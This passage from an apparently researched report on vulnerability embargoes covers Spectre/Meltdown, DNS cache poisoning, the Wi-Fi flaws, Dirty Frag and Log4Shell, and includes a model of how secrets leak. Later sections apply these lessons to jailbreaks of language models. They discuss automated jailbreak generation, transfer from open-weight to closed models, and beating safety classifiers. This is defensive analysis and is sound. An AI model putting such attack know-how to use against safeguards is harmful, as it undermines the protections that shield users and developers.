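Leaving Lenovo out would also have put its customers at a disadvantage. Lenovo could advise them on 3 January because it had already worked on the problem with its suppliers. Manion told the senators that it is hard to run a large case without telling foreign companies, and harder still to control what those companies tell their governments.

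The companies gave two explanations for not telling the US government. Intel said that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January but the leak came first. Linton said that the government could not have helped to solve the problem. Intel made a similar argument about the operators of power stations and hospitals, writing that telling them early would not have produced fixes any faster and would have raised the risk of a leak.

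Manion disagreed, arguing that the people who protect critical infrastructure need accurate advice ready when a flaw becomes public, even if they contribute nothing to the fix. But telling governments raises a problem of fairness, since a company that tells one has to explain why it did not tell the others. Microsoft has a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of flaws, but that notice would have come too late for Spectre and Meltdown because the embargo broke six days early.

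At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 11 July 2018, Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to notify the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Manion said that the wait was "probably too long" and that he was "stumped" about why the companies had abandoned the usual practice of telling the government promptly, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Intel declined to testify, so Arm was the only company there to answer questions. Kim blamed the novelty and complexity of the flaws. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to explore ways to make the government's equipment suppliers report serious flaws to Homeland Security, but Thune, the committee's chairman, hoped that companies would change without a law.

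When researchers found another variant of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in 2018, Arm briefed Homeland Security before publication. It also gave about a month's notice to the affected manufacturers that used its ready-made designs, which it hadn't told about the original flaws until January.

### What it cost to be left out

In January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven of the companies that had known about the flaws during the embargo. In a passage quoted by Defense Daily, they noted that fewer than ten companies had been part of the original disclosure in June 2017, so the embargo had probably harmed others.

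Smaller cloud companies were the most clearly harmed. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected, but Joyent, a smaller competitor, had to start from nothing. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill, its chief technology officer. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January, and Rackspace had several teams working on one later that month.

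Katie McLaughlin of Divio, a small company that hosts websites, said that Divio had no warning and that the operating system it used did not yet have all the fixes. Divio limited the damage by putting customers' sites into a read-only mode, which kept them online but stopped anyone from changing them. It also moved some services to data centres run by Amazon, which had been warned under the embargo and already had the repaired software there. Three weeks later, Divio's platform was still not quite back to normal. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, worried that giving early warnings to only the largest cloud companies would put everyone else at a competitive disadvantage.

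With earlier notice, Divio could have prepared, as Microsoft did when it warned its Azure cloud users in advance about compulsory maintenance. Divio still could not have written its own fix for the Linux kernel. A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model would be in much the same position during an embargo on a jailbreak. It may not be able to retrain the model, but with some warning it could have a safety classifier ready.

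The official advice was also poor at first. US-CERT initially linked to an advisory from CERT/CC, whose staff had learned of the flaws that same day. It said the only way to "fully remove" the flaws was to replace the processor. That was close to the truth about the hardware, but it didn't help anyone with a thousand servers to protect that week. US-CERT later told people to install the updates.

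### How the secret came out

Linux developers normally post proposed changes to an open mailing list, where anyone can read and criticise them. The defence against Meltdown, called page-table isolation, was a large change, and its developers worked on it openly under the cover story that it would strengthen an existing protection that hides the kernel's location in memory. Cook called this explanation plausible, and Edge's report adds that it was "highly suspect".

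The patch slowed computers down. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, usually blocks such changes, but he let this one through quickly. Outsiders noticed, and Willison (2018), in *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, quotes one who thought the patch looked like a security fix prepared "under pressure from a deadline". Manion dates the first public signs to November 2017.

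Just after Christmas, an AMD engineer posted a change that would switch the new protection off on AMD processors, since they did not have the Meltdown flaw. AMD had an understandable reason to want this, because the protection would have slowed its customers' computers for no benefit. But the message explaining the change referred to speculative memory accesses, which hinted at what the public patch was for. "AMD basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities," Jake Williams said in SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. Williams thought the wording was either deliberate or extremely careless.

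People on Twitter began sharing and testing their guesses. On 2 January, the technology news site *The Register* reported a serious flaw in Intel processors. By the next day someone had published code that demonstrated the flaw, and the companies released their accounts six days early.

Outsiders worked out the secret from a repair that insiders had to make in public, so no insider had to leak it. A developer that repaired an open-weight model in a public code repository could give outsiders similar clues, particularly if it was in an unusual hurry.

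Developers had no cover story for the Spectre fixes. Cook said any mention of speculative execution would have given Spectre away, so they had to prepare the fixes in private. Corbet thought the secrecy made the fixes worse. When the embargo broke, the Linux patches for Spectre were clearly not in good shape, and some did not fix what they were supposed to.

### Repairs that did damage

The updates caused plenty of trouble of their own. Manion gave the Senate a partial list:

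- Intel's microcode update made some computers unstable, with unexpected reboots.
- A Windows update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting.
- The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the system's protected memory and take complete control of the computer, a worse hole than the one it was meant to close.
- Changes to Windows broke some antivirus programs, which in turn could stop a computer from receiving later security updates.

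Some staff and contractors at the US State Department had computers that crashed after the updates, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). Microsoft had told several antivirus makers about the flaws beforehand, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, so advance warning did not prevent every such problem.

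Even a working update made computers slower, and busy servers slowed the most. Manion advised people to think carefully before installing one. For a cloud company the danger was serious enough to justify the slowdown, but an individual user might gain little, and the operator of an industrial plant should test an update thoroughly first. Some people did not have the choice, because microcode updates were still "not yet broadly available" more than a month after publication, according to Microsoft's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices*.

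The early leak forced Red Hat to rush out its patches, but six more days would hardly have been enough to correct fixes that had gone wrong after seven months. The flaws were difficult, and many of the people who knew how to repair operating systems joined late and worked separately, when they could have started in the summer.

### Success or failure

Doerr found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had held for so long with thousands of people working on it. Cook thought the embargo had been relatively successful and the real failure was in who was notified. Cook pointed out that if the flaws had become public in July, the world would have waited months for any fix. Manion similarly called the process "reasonably successful" but thought it leaned too far towards preventing leaks. Manion also thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

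People who had to do the work judged the process more harshly. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Jiri Kosina (2018), a Linux developer at the distributor SUSE, told fellow kernel developers that the fixes had reached users but that the process had done lasting personal and business damage to almost everyone who took part, and that another round like it would not be sustainable. Andy Lutomirski, one of those developers, replied that fewer than five people outside Intel who worked on the main version of Linux had been told in good time. Those few had no way to talk to the distributors' engineers. Kocher, who helped find the flaws, remembered "a big, complicated mess" in which some companies were kept informed and others were not.

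Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, argued that it would have been better to disclose the flaws publicly and let the whole community work on them, because governments that monitor companies' communications probably learned of them along with the insiders. This is a good argument if hostile states are the only attackers who matter, but it is weaker if criminals matter too, because public disclosure would have given them the details in June, when no fix was close.

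Cook's split verdict fits the evidence best, but its two halves are connected. The embargo had to last seven months partly because its organisers chose badly whom to tell. If work on Linux sped up once the maintainers knew, telling them in June might have allowed a shorter embargo. A longer embargo also gives the secret more time to leak, but the organisers seem to have worried much more about telling more people.

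### The rules that Linux adopted

In August 2018, Intel disclosed L1TF, another flaw of the same family. Kosina counted it among the cases that Linux had been unready for, but others thought it had gone better. Thomas Gleixner, who maintains the part of Linux that deals with Intel-type processors, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018) that Intel had told the kernel developers reasonably early and, unlike with Spectre and Meltdown, had let everyone involved talk to each other. He still complained of some minor problems in bringing in key people.

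The kernel developers then discussed how to make this normal. Hardware companies usually ask outsiders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that makes them liable for a leak. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2018), a senior kernel developer, objected that some kernel developers were not legally allowed to sign one. Lutomirski wanted "the opposite of an NDA", a gentlemen's agreement that would let the relevant people talk to one another despite any contracts they had already signed. It would have a fixed end date, which developers could refuse to extend. Gleixner wanted to hear about flaws as soon as possible, because he would rather keep a finished fix in a hidden repository for a month or two than rush when an embargo broke early.

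The procedure in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* incorporates much of this. A company or researcher reporting a hardware flaw writes to an encrypted mailing list run by three security officers, Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner. The officers choose developers to work on the flaw and create a separate encrypted list for the case. Each developer promises to follow a memorandum of understanding instead of signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who breaks the promise loses access to the case and to all future ones, which the kernel community considers a highly effective deterrent.

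Several of the rules address problems from 2017. The reporting company should give the developers a list of everyone else it has told or should tell, so that developers at different companies can find each other. If the team needs another expert, it can bring one in unless the company objects within five working days. The developers keep their patches in a private repository and may not use shared equipment, such as an employer's systems for building and testing software, where colleagues might notice the work. The embargo should last only as long as the fixes require, and nobody should extend it for a conference talk, because developers have to keep revising unpublished patches as the rest of Linux changes.

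The procedure does less for those who only install fixes. The kernel developers give no advance notice outside the team, so everyone else gets the patches when they are published. A company like Divio would still learn of the next flaw only on the day of publication, though a finished fix should be available by then if the chip maker told the kernel developers early enough.

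## How embargoed secrets get out

An embargoed secret can get out in four ways. A fix can reveal the flaw, as when outsiders worked out Spectre and Meltdown from patches that Linux developers had to post in public. A recipient, meaning anyone told under the embargo, can talk. An outsider can infer the flaw from hints, such as a partial announcement. An outsider can also rediscover the flaw without knowing that an embargo exists.

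Choosing recipients carefully guards against leaks, but it can't stop someone else from finding the flaw independently. In 2026, many people were using similar AI tools to search the same code, and some open-source maintainers decided that independent discovery had become too fast for embargoes to make sense.

### A guess and a confirmation

In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could send a DNS server's users to a machine of the attacker's choice by planting a false address in the server's memory, a technique called cache poisoning. In tests, Kaminsky could do this in less than ten seconds, according to *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008).

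According to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an organisation for people who run DNS servers, vendors met at Microsoft's offices on 31 March to discuss the problem, and almost all of them released fixes together on 8 July, 99 days later. Kaminsky planned to hold back the method until a talk on 6 August, to give operators 29 days to install the fixes, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. The method came out on 21 July, 13 days after the fixes.

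The vendors' fix did not directly reveal the flaw, because researchers had recommended the same change for years against other attacks of this kind. It raised the number of combinations an attacker might have to guess from about 65,000 to as many as 4 billion. But CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), the notice that went out with the fixes, named the type of attack, which gave skilled readers a place to start.

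Halvar Flake, a security researcher who knew little about DNS, was one of those who tried to work out the flaw. In *DNS Speculation* (2008), Flake supported everything about Kaminsky's handling of it except the request for silence. Flake argued that if an average security person would need N days to find the answer, a clever criminal with money at stake might need only a quarter of that. Without public speculation, nobody would learn N, and operators might believe they had a month when they had a day. Flake then posted a guess, after reading a beginner's guide to DNS for a few minutes every other evening.

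The guess was close but incomplete. The security company Matasano, which knew the details from calls with Kaminsky, then published an explanation it seemed to have written in advance. It soon took the post down, but natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, had already saved a copy from a news feed and passed it on. A working exploit appeared two days later. On 30 July, PCWorld reported that someone had poisoned an AT&T server, and the person who had published the first exploit was among those affected.

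So the secret got out because an outsider inferred it and a recipient talked. If Flake's 13 days are a fair value for N, a capable criminal would have needed about three days, so the secrecy probably gave little protection against the best attackers. It gave more protection against attackers who needed Matasano's post to solve the problem.

Operators installed the fixes unusually quickly. Kaminsky (2009), in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, reported that about 66% of servers had them after a month, whereas the organisers had expected 50% after a year. This speed is hard to attribute to the secrecy, because more than half of that month came after the leak, and a public exploit gives operators a strong reason to hurry.

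### Fixes that came out early

A fix can also appear before anyone has announced the flaw. This happened with KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi encryption that Mathy Vanhoef found. Vanhoef began telling vendors around 14 July 2017 and proposed to publish at the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, objected that it was discouraging to hold back a finished fix for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release its fix silently.

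By then, vendors' replies had persuaded Vanhoef that the flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard itself and affected far more products than expected. CERT/CC joined the case and sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. OpenBSD released its fix on 30 August, before the flaw became public on 16 October. *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (2017) quotes Vanhoef, who later called the compromise a bad decision because others might have found the flaw by studying the fix. Fichtner (2017) replied in the same discussion that it was odd to call the release a concession, since 30 August matched the original deadline.

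Something similar happened with FragAttacks, a group of Wi-Fi flaws that Vanhoef made public on 11 May 2021. Two industry bodies, the Wi-Fi Alliance and the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet, had supervised a nine-month embargo, and the flaws stayed secret throughout. Microsoft had committed to releasing fixes on 9 March and went ahead when the others postponed publication, according to Slashdot's *Tech Industry Quietly Patches FragAttacks Wi-Fi Flaws That Leak Data, Weaken Security*. Intel also fixed its products without mentioning the flaws. Linux distributors knew about the flaws by 7 May, when Solar Designer (2021), in *various 802.11 security issues*, wrote to their private mailing list with a subject line that gave the hour of publication.

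In both Wi-Fi cases, the publication date moved after a vendor had prepared for the earlier one. A coordinator who wants to extend an embargo should first check who has already scheduled a release.

Disclosure went much worse in 2026 for Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and submitted patches to the public mailing list for networking code. Publication was planned for 12 May, but an outsider published a working exploit for one of the flaws on 7 May, the same day Kim sent the details to the Linux distributors' private list.

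SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came entirely from the public fix, not from an insider's leak as some people had assumed. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, had publicly remarked that the change resembled the fix for another recent flaw, Copy Fail. SiCk read the change, saw how to use it and wrote the exploit, without knowing about the embargo. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, replied that this showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. Kim then published everything with the distributors' agreement, although the other flaw still had no fix the next day.

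| Case | Fix visible to outsiders | Flaw public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 8 July 2008 | 21 July 2008 | 13 days |
| KRACK (OpenBSD's fix) | 30 August 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 47 days |
| FragAttacks (Microsoft's fix) | 9 March 2021 | 11 May 2021 | 63 days |
| Dirty Frag | 29–30 April 2026 at the earliest | 7 May 2026 | About a week |

Four cases can't show that AI caused the pattern in this table, and the cases differed in other ways. The DNS vendors announced that their fix was urgent, whereas OpenBSD and Microsoft said nothing. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so its fix was harder to study than a change to Linux. When the Dirty Frag fix appeared, people already knew from Copy Fail what to look for. SiCk did not credit AI with the exploit. The safest conclusion is that a silent fix may go unnoticed for weeks, but the people in an embargo have no good way to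 tell whether it will.

### A formula for how long a secret lasts

A simple model helps to compare the risk from recipients with the risk of rediscovery. Suppose that each of n recipients has the same small chance, λ, of letting the secret out on any given day, whether by talking, releasing a revealing fix or dropping a hint. Outsiders have a combined chance, μ, of finding the flaw independently that day. The secret then gets through one day with a probability of about 1 − (nλ + μ). If the rates stay constant and the events are independent, the chance that it survives t days is

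exp(−(nλ + μ)t)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose λ is 0.0005, so a recipient lets out a secret once every 2,000 days on average, and μ is 0.001, or one rediscovery every 1,000 days. With 8 recipients, nλ + μ is 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005. Over 90 days the exponent is −0.45, which gives a 64% chance that the secret survives. The table also shows what happens if rediscovery becomes 30 times as fast.

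| Recipients | Daily rediscovery rate μ | Survives 14 days | Survives 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 93% | 64% |
| 40 | 0.001 | 75% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 62% | 5% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 50% | 1% |

If rediscovery is slow, the number of recipients strongly affects whether a 90-day embargo holds. If it is fast, a 90-day embargo will probably fail however few people know, and shortening the embargo helps much more than limiting the number of recipients. At the higher value of μ, an embargo shared with 40 organisations for 14 days is about ten times as likely to hold as one shared with 8 for 90 days.

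The number of recipients also matters less if some of them join late. A recipient told four days before publication, as some of the Linux distributors may have been with FragAttacks, adds only 4λ to the exponent, which raises the risk by at most about 0.2 percentage points. An organiser can account for this by replacing nt in the formula with the sum of the days each recipient holds the secret.

These rates are assumptions, and the leak rate may be much too high. If 10,000 cases had each involved a single recipient for 45 days, a λ of 0.0005 would have produced about 225 leaks. Manion knew of only a few leaks in more than 10,000 cases. But people have more reason to talk about a flaw that affects the whole industry than about a minor one.

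Leaks and rediscoveries are probably not independent either. Flake, an outsider, made a guess that prompted Matasano, a recipient of the secret, to publish its post. Vendors are also more likely to give something away while shipping fixes than while reading the report. Rediscoveries tend to cluster when many people study the same subject, as with Spectre and Meltdown.

Some flaws are also much easier to find than others, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose half of all flaws have a μ of 0.06 and the rest are so obscure that nobody else finds them, so the average is still 0.03. With 8 recipients, an obscure flaw has a 70% chance of staying secret for 90 days, while an easy one has almost none. About 35% of these embargoes would survive, compared with the 5% in the table. Refusing every long embargo would rule out the ones that were likely to hold.

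Finally, someone who rediscovers a secret may keep quiet about it. The formula gives the chance that no outsider knows, which can be much lower than the chance that nothing appears in public.

### What AI did to rediscovery in 2026

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security, on 28 April 2026. Jeremy Stanley coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, which were receiving a flood of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat an AI-assisted discovery, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

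Jacob Bachmeyer argued that two people who ask an LLM similar questions will get similar answers, so maintainers should treat whatever one of them finds as already public. In a later message, Bachmeyer (2026) added that a maintainer hears only from the people who report a flaw and cannot know who else found it with the same tool and said nothing. On this view, maintainers should refuse any embargo that delays a fix. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux developer, argued that embargoes now work against security because users stay exposed while everyone waits. He did not think the model's strength mattered much, since a determined attacker could run a small model several times. If he is right, keeping the strongest models away from the public will not prevent rediscovery.

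Several maintainers offered evidence:

- At Red Hat, Lang (2026) saw independent groups using LLMs report the same flaw while it was still under embargo.
- The Linux kernel developers received duplicates within the few days that it takes to merge a fix, according to Kroah-Hartman (2026).
- Tarreau counted up to three reports of one kernel flaw within two days.
- In Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows computers, Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of valid security bugs arrived more than once.

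Only the Samba estimate gives the share of flaws with duplicate reports, so it is the only one that can suggest a value for μ. Bagnall did not say how far apart the reports came. If a third of flaws were found again within 14 days, μ would be about 0.029, almost the same as the higher value in the table. If that took 90 days, μ would be about 0.0045, and 8 recipients would still have a 47% chance of keeping a secret that long. Both values count only people who told Samba what they had found, so they leave out criminals.

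In an exchange on 6 May quoted in Tarreau's *Documentation* (2026), Linus Torvalds proposed a firm rule that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should count as public. Tarreau thought this "99.9% true" but wanted an exception for finders who had done most of the work themselves and used the model only as an aid. But most finders wrongly believed they had done something exceptional, as the duplicate reports showed.

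An earlier version of the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* suggested a public report for a flaw that anyone could find with a widely available scanning tool. Under the revised version, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because several researchers often report the same bug to the security team on the same day. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that this rule arrived with Linux 7.1. The rule has no clear exception, but the finder should still withhold the reproducer, the instructions or code that trigger the bug, and give it to the maintainers if they ask.

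If nobody outside knows about a bug, the kernel team can still delay a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large releases. It releases fixes for public bugs immediately. Bugs found with AI now count as public, so they get no embargo.

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a separate limit for distributors, with a maximum embargo of 14 days for flaws reported to the private lists for Linux and other distributions, and recommends less than 7. This limit is much older than the AI debate. The embargo starts when the finder writes to the list, whether or not a fix exists, while the kernel team's starts when a fix is ready. Kernel developers therefore ask finders not to contact the distributors until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

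Openwall generally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. It has made exceptions for some kernel flaws, for example when the fix does not look like a security repair. Such an embargo fails if someone recognises the fix, as happened with Dirty Frag. A member of Openwall's list that leaks a secret must tell the finder and the list at once, investigate, and report how it will prevent another leak.

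A fourteen-day limit is too short for some flaws. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), who helps run the lists, acknowledged that fourteen days might not be enough for many processor flaws like Spectre, and said it was lucky that almost all of those had stayed off the lists. A short limit works best when someone else has already done the slow part of the repair.

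### The case for keeping embargoes

In a reply in *Documentation* (2026), Joshua Peisach objected that a flaw anyone could find is not necessarily one that many people know about. Peisach argued that AI makes flaws easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. Publishing at once reveals a flaw to everyone, including attackers who would never have looked. Peisach cited Dirty Frag, which received its own website while there was still no patch. Peisach also wondered whether the kernel's new rule could be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs.

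This is a strong argument against publishing a flaw that has no fix, especially when the attackers are unskilled. It is a weaker reason to wait once a fix exists. The kernel developers partly addressed it by keeping reproducers private, though Dirty Frag suggests that a skilled person may not need one.

Someone writing as ROI AI (2026), from a company's sales address, doubted that duplicates were common. ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of the flaws reported to that project were duplicates, as in Samba, the chance of seeing none in twelve reports would be less than 1%. So either the rate varies widely between projects or the maintainers had not yet checked. ROI AI also argued that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure, and that duplicates are useful because they show which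 flaws to fix first.

The next day, Stanley summarised colleagues' other reasons for keeping embargoes. One was that LLMs are slow and expensive, so the claim that somebody else could find a flaw with one amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find anything. The argument was reasonable in theory, but it fits poorly with the duplicates that kernel developers were seeing within days.

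The colleagues responded more convincingly to the worry that an AI company might train on a maintainer's conversations and so reveal an embargoed flaw to other users. They estimated that new data took about six months to reach a public model, whereas Stanley's projects allow embargoes of at most 90 days. Some business contracts also forbid such training. Dahlman (2026) noted that 14 days is far shorter than the time it takes to train a model. Kroah-Hartman, however, believed that data entered into LLMs was effectively public, partly because outside companies monitor the output. Better privacy terms would not solve the main problem, because two people can find the same flaw with the same model even if it isn't trained on either person's conversations.

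Bagnall argued instead that if AI helps attackers turn one vendor's fix into an exploit faster, it becomes more important for all vendors to release their fixes together. Bagnall was defending coordinated fixes more than secrecy, but it is difficult to coordinate fixes without some secrecy. For a flaw in a single project, immediate repair is often the better choice. But when many vendors need to act, AI shortens the time the slower ones have to catch up after the first release.

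Quiet fixes solve only part of the problem. Before releasing a fix, Tarreau removes unneeded details from its description, which may protect users from people looking for clues. Yves-Alexis Perez complained that this also hides important repairs from the distributors who need to pass them on. Kroah-Hartman replied by suggesting a feed of security fixes that projects would have to report under a new European Union law, but that was still about 18 months away.

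Coopersmith (2026), who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, observed that the makers of three widely used DNS servers seemed to share Stanley's original view. Handling so many reports in private had overwhelmed the projects' coordinators and led to accidental leaks, and a public report would let more people help. Stanley, though, did not abandon embargoes, and decided to keep reminding colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful about what they typed into public LLMs.

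### Whether people rediscover jailbreaks as quickly

All of these duplicates were software flaws, so they are a weak guide to how quickly people rediscover jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may spread faster because finding one doesn't require reading code, and many people try for fun as well as for harm. People can also use an AI model to write and test attacks automatically. If two people give the same model the same task, they may end up with similar jailbreaks, as Bachmeyer expected with bugs.

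But a closed model is harder to search than open source code. Its developer can limit how often someone queries it and suspend accounts that keep triggering the safety classifier. A universal jailbreak that also beats the classifier may take weeks of skilled work, which would make it more like Tarreau's rare exception than an ordinary bug. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the best attack template on one small model was usually not the best on another, which suggests that people working on different models may settle on different attacks. Attackers can test an open-weight model privately as often as they like, so a jailbreak developed on one and then transferred to closed models might be the easiest to rediscover.

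Rediscovery is also less clearly defined for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Two reports describe the same software flaw if one repair resolves both. Counting only identical prompts would make rediscovery of jailbreaks look much rarer than it is, because two jailbreaks can use the same idea without sharing a sentence. A more useful test is whether a defence built against one jailbreak also stops the other.

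Developers of closed models could measure this better than most software vendors can. A developer that pays for jailbreak reports can record how often different people submit the same technique, and how many days apart. Once it learns of an embargoed jailbreak, it can also search whatever conversations it has kept for earlier uses by people who never reported it. That would catch some of the silent finders Bachmeyer worried about, and if there were several, an embargo would have little secrecy left to protect. Developers of open-weight models can't search the copies other people run, so finding no earlier uses in a closed model's logs would not prove that nobody had found the attack.

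## Log4Shell and vendors that were not ready

The organisers of an embargo have to know whom to tell. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in free software. So many products included that software that nobody could have listed all their vendors. Most vendors learned about the flaw at the same time as attackers, and many then had to find out whether their products contained it.

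### A logging library that ran strangers' code

Programs keep logs, which are records of what they do, so that engineers can work out what went wrong. Log4j is a library that keeps logs for Java programs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that supports open-source projects. In 2013 they accepted a feature from an outside contributor that made Log4j fetch information from another computer if a log message contained an instruction to do so.

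Logs often include text from strangers, such as whatever someone types into a login box. An attacker could type an instruction that pointed to the attacker's server, and Log4j would download code from there and run it. The attack needed no password and no mistake by a user. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that US government analysts scored the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. The board was a panel of officials and company experts that studied major security incidents.

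Speakers at the 2016 Black Hat conference had shown how attackers could use this kind of lookup to run code, but nobody reported that Log4j was vulnerable until five years later.

### Fifteen days

On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. Apache decided that an embargo would be impractical because so many people used Log4j, and planned to write a fix as fast as it could. The Chinese government reportedly later penalised Alibaba Cloud for not telling it about the flaw sooner.

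The Log4j developers wrote the fix in public, posting two proposed changes on 29 and 30 November. The title of one named the feature that attackers could abuse. The developers added the fix to the public code on 5 December and marked a version for testing the next day, without publishing a security notice.

On 9 December the engineer wrote to Apache again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. Reports of real attacks soon appeared on Twitter, and Apache released the fix on 10 December, earlier than planned.

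The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the test version. BoundaryX did not answer the board's questions, so this is unconfirmed. If the board is right, the flaw leaked in the same way as Spectre, Meltdown and Dirty Frag, ten days after the first clue appeared. CERT/CC's *Apache Log4j allows insecure JNDI lookups* says the flaw became public on 29 November, the date of the first proposed change. The board recommends that projects treat any visible security fix in their code as a disclosure and publish their notice at the same time.

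Few people seem to have noticed the clue before 9 December. One technology company saw the attack in use on 1 and 2 December, but judged the activity consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The board looked at classified and commercial data and found no other use of the flaw before it became public.

The first fix was incomplete, and researchers who started examining Log4j after the publicity found more flaws:

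| Fixed version | Flaw published | What an attacker could do before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Run code by getting a line of text into the log |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Run code despite the first fix, under some settings |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | Send Log4j into an endless loop |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Run code after changing Log4j's configuration file |

The later flaws were harder to exploit or did less damage. For example, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* rates the endless loop as only moderately severe. But staying fully up to date meant installing four versions in 18 days, over the Christmas holidays. The board heard complaints of "patching fatigue".

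### Why nobody could have drawn up the list

Anyone can download Log4j without registering, so Apache has no list of customers. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Apache's president, David Nalley, did not know how many products used the code when Senator Josh Hawley asked him. People had downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times in the three months before the flaw became public.

The best count comes from Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. Google (2021) found that more than 17,000 packages there, about 4% of the total, had at least one version that depended on the vulnerable part of Log4j. A typical security flaw affects less than 0.1%. The count leaves out programs that companies distribute themselves or write for their own use.

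Most of those packages did not use Log4j directly. A payroll program might use a library for printing reports, which uses a library for reading databases, which uses Log4j. The payroll program's developers might never have heard of Log4j. An earlier, wider count by Google covered about 35,900 packages, including some that turned out to be safe. Over 80% of them were more than one step away from Log4j. Most were five steps away, and some were nine.

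Many vendors did not know that their products contained Log4j. Brad Arkin, Cisco's chief security officer, told a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in February 2022 that Cisco had to look for it in its internal systems, the hardware it sold and its cloud services (*Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, 2023). A software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, should make such a search quick. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used these lists, and none had found Log4j with them. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers.

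A complete list would not have made an embargo much more practical. Suppose Apache had told one person for each of the roughly 7,000 packages that used Log4j directly. If each recipient let a secret out once every 2,000 days on average, as in the earlier example, the secret would have had about a 3% chance of lasting one day. If the recipients were 100 times as discreet, it would have had a 61% chance of lasting 14 days, even if nobody rediscovered the flaw. Apache would still not have told anyone further along the chain, such as the makers of the payroll program.

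### Coordination in public

CERT/CC opened a case on 13 December, four days after the flaw became public. Its invitations normally reveal almost nothing, but CERT/CC's *VU#930724* (2021) named the flaw in the subject line and said the case was mainly for collecting vendors' status. CERT/CC was now using a process built for embargoes to track who was affected. It published its notice two days after opening the case and had revised it 90 times by April 2024.

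The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, published a list of products online on the same day that CERT/CC opened its case. CISA built the first version from lists that two security researchers, Kevin Beaumont and SwitHak, had already compiled. The list marked each product as unknown, affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Customers could learn more from these labels than from CERT/CC's, which grouped fixed and unfixed products under "affected".

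Information was published quickly, but with less checking. CISA's list included vendor statements that the agency had not reviewed, and CISA told readers to verify some of its other material themselves. Security staff also received a lot of advice from researchers, vendors, journalists and governments, and some of it was out of date within days. For example, CERT/CC warned that several early workarounds had proved incomplete.

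Some of the coordination was still private. CISA set up chat channels with security and technology companies, and the companies used them to share 17 analyses of the attacks days before publishing them. They could do this because they were sharing information about attackers, and the flaw was no longer a secret.

While they waited for vendors, many organisations used temporary defences they could apply themselves. They set firewalls to block messages that looked like the attack, stopped vulnerable servers from connecting to outside computers, or deleted the file in Log4j that performed the lookups. Some disconnected machines entirely. Google had a ready-made firewall rule for its cloud customers by 11 December, but attackers could get round a firewall by disguising the text of their messages. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026),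 which recorded unsolicited internet traffic in India from December 2021 to October 2025, found more of this disguise over time.

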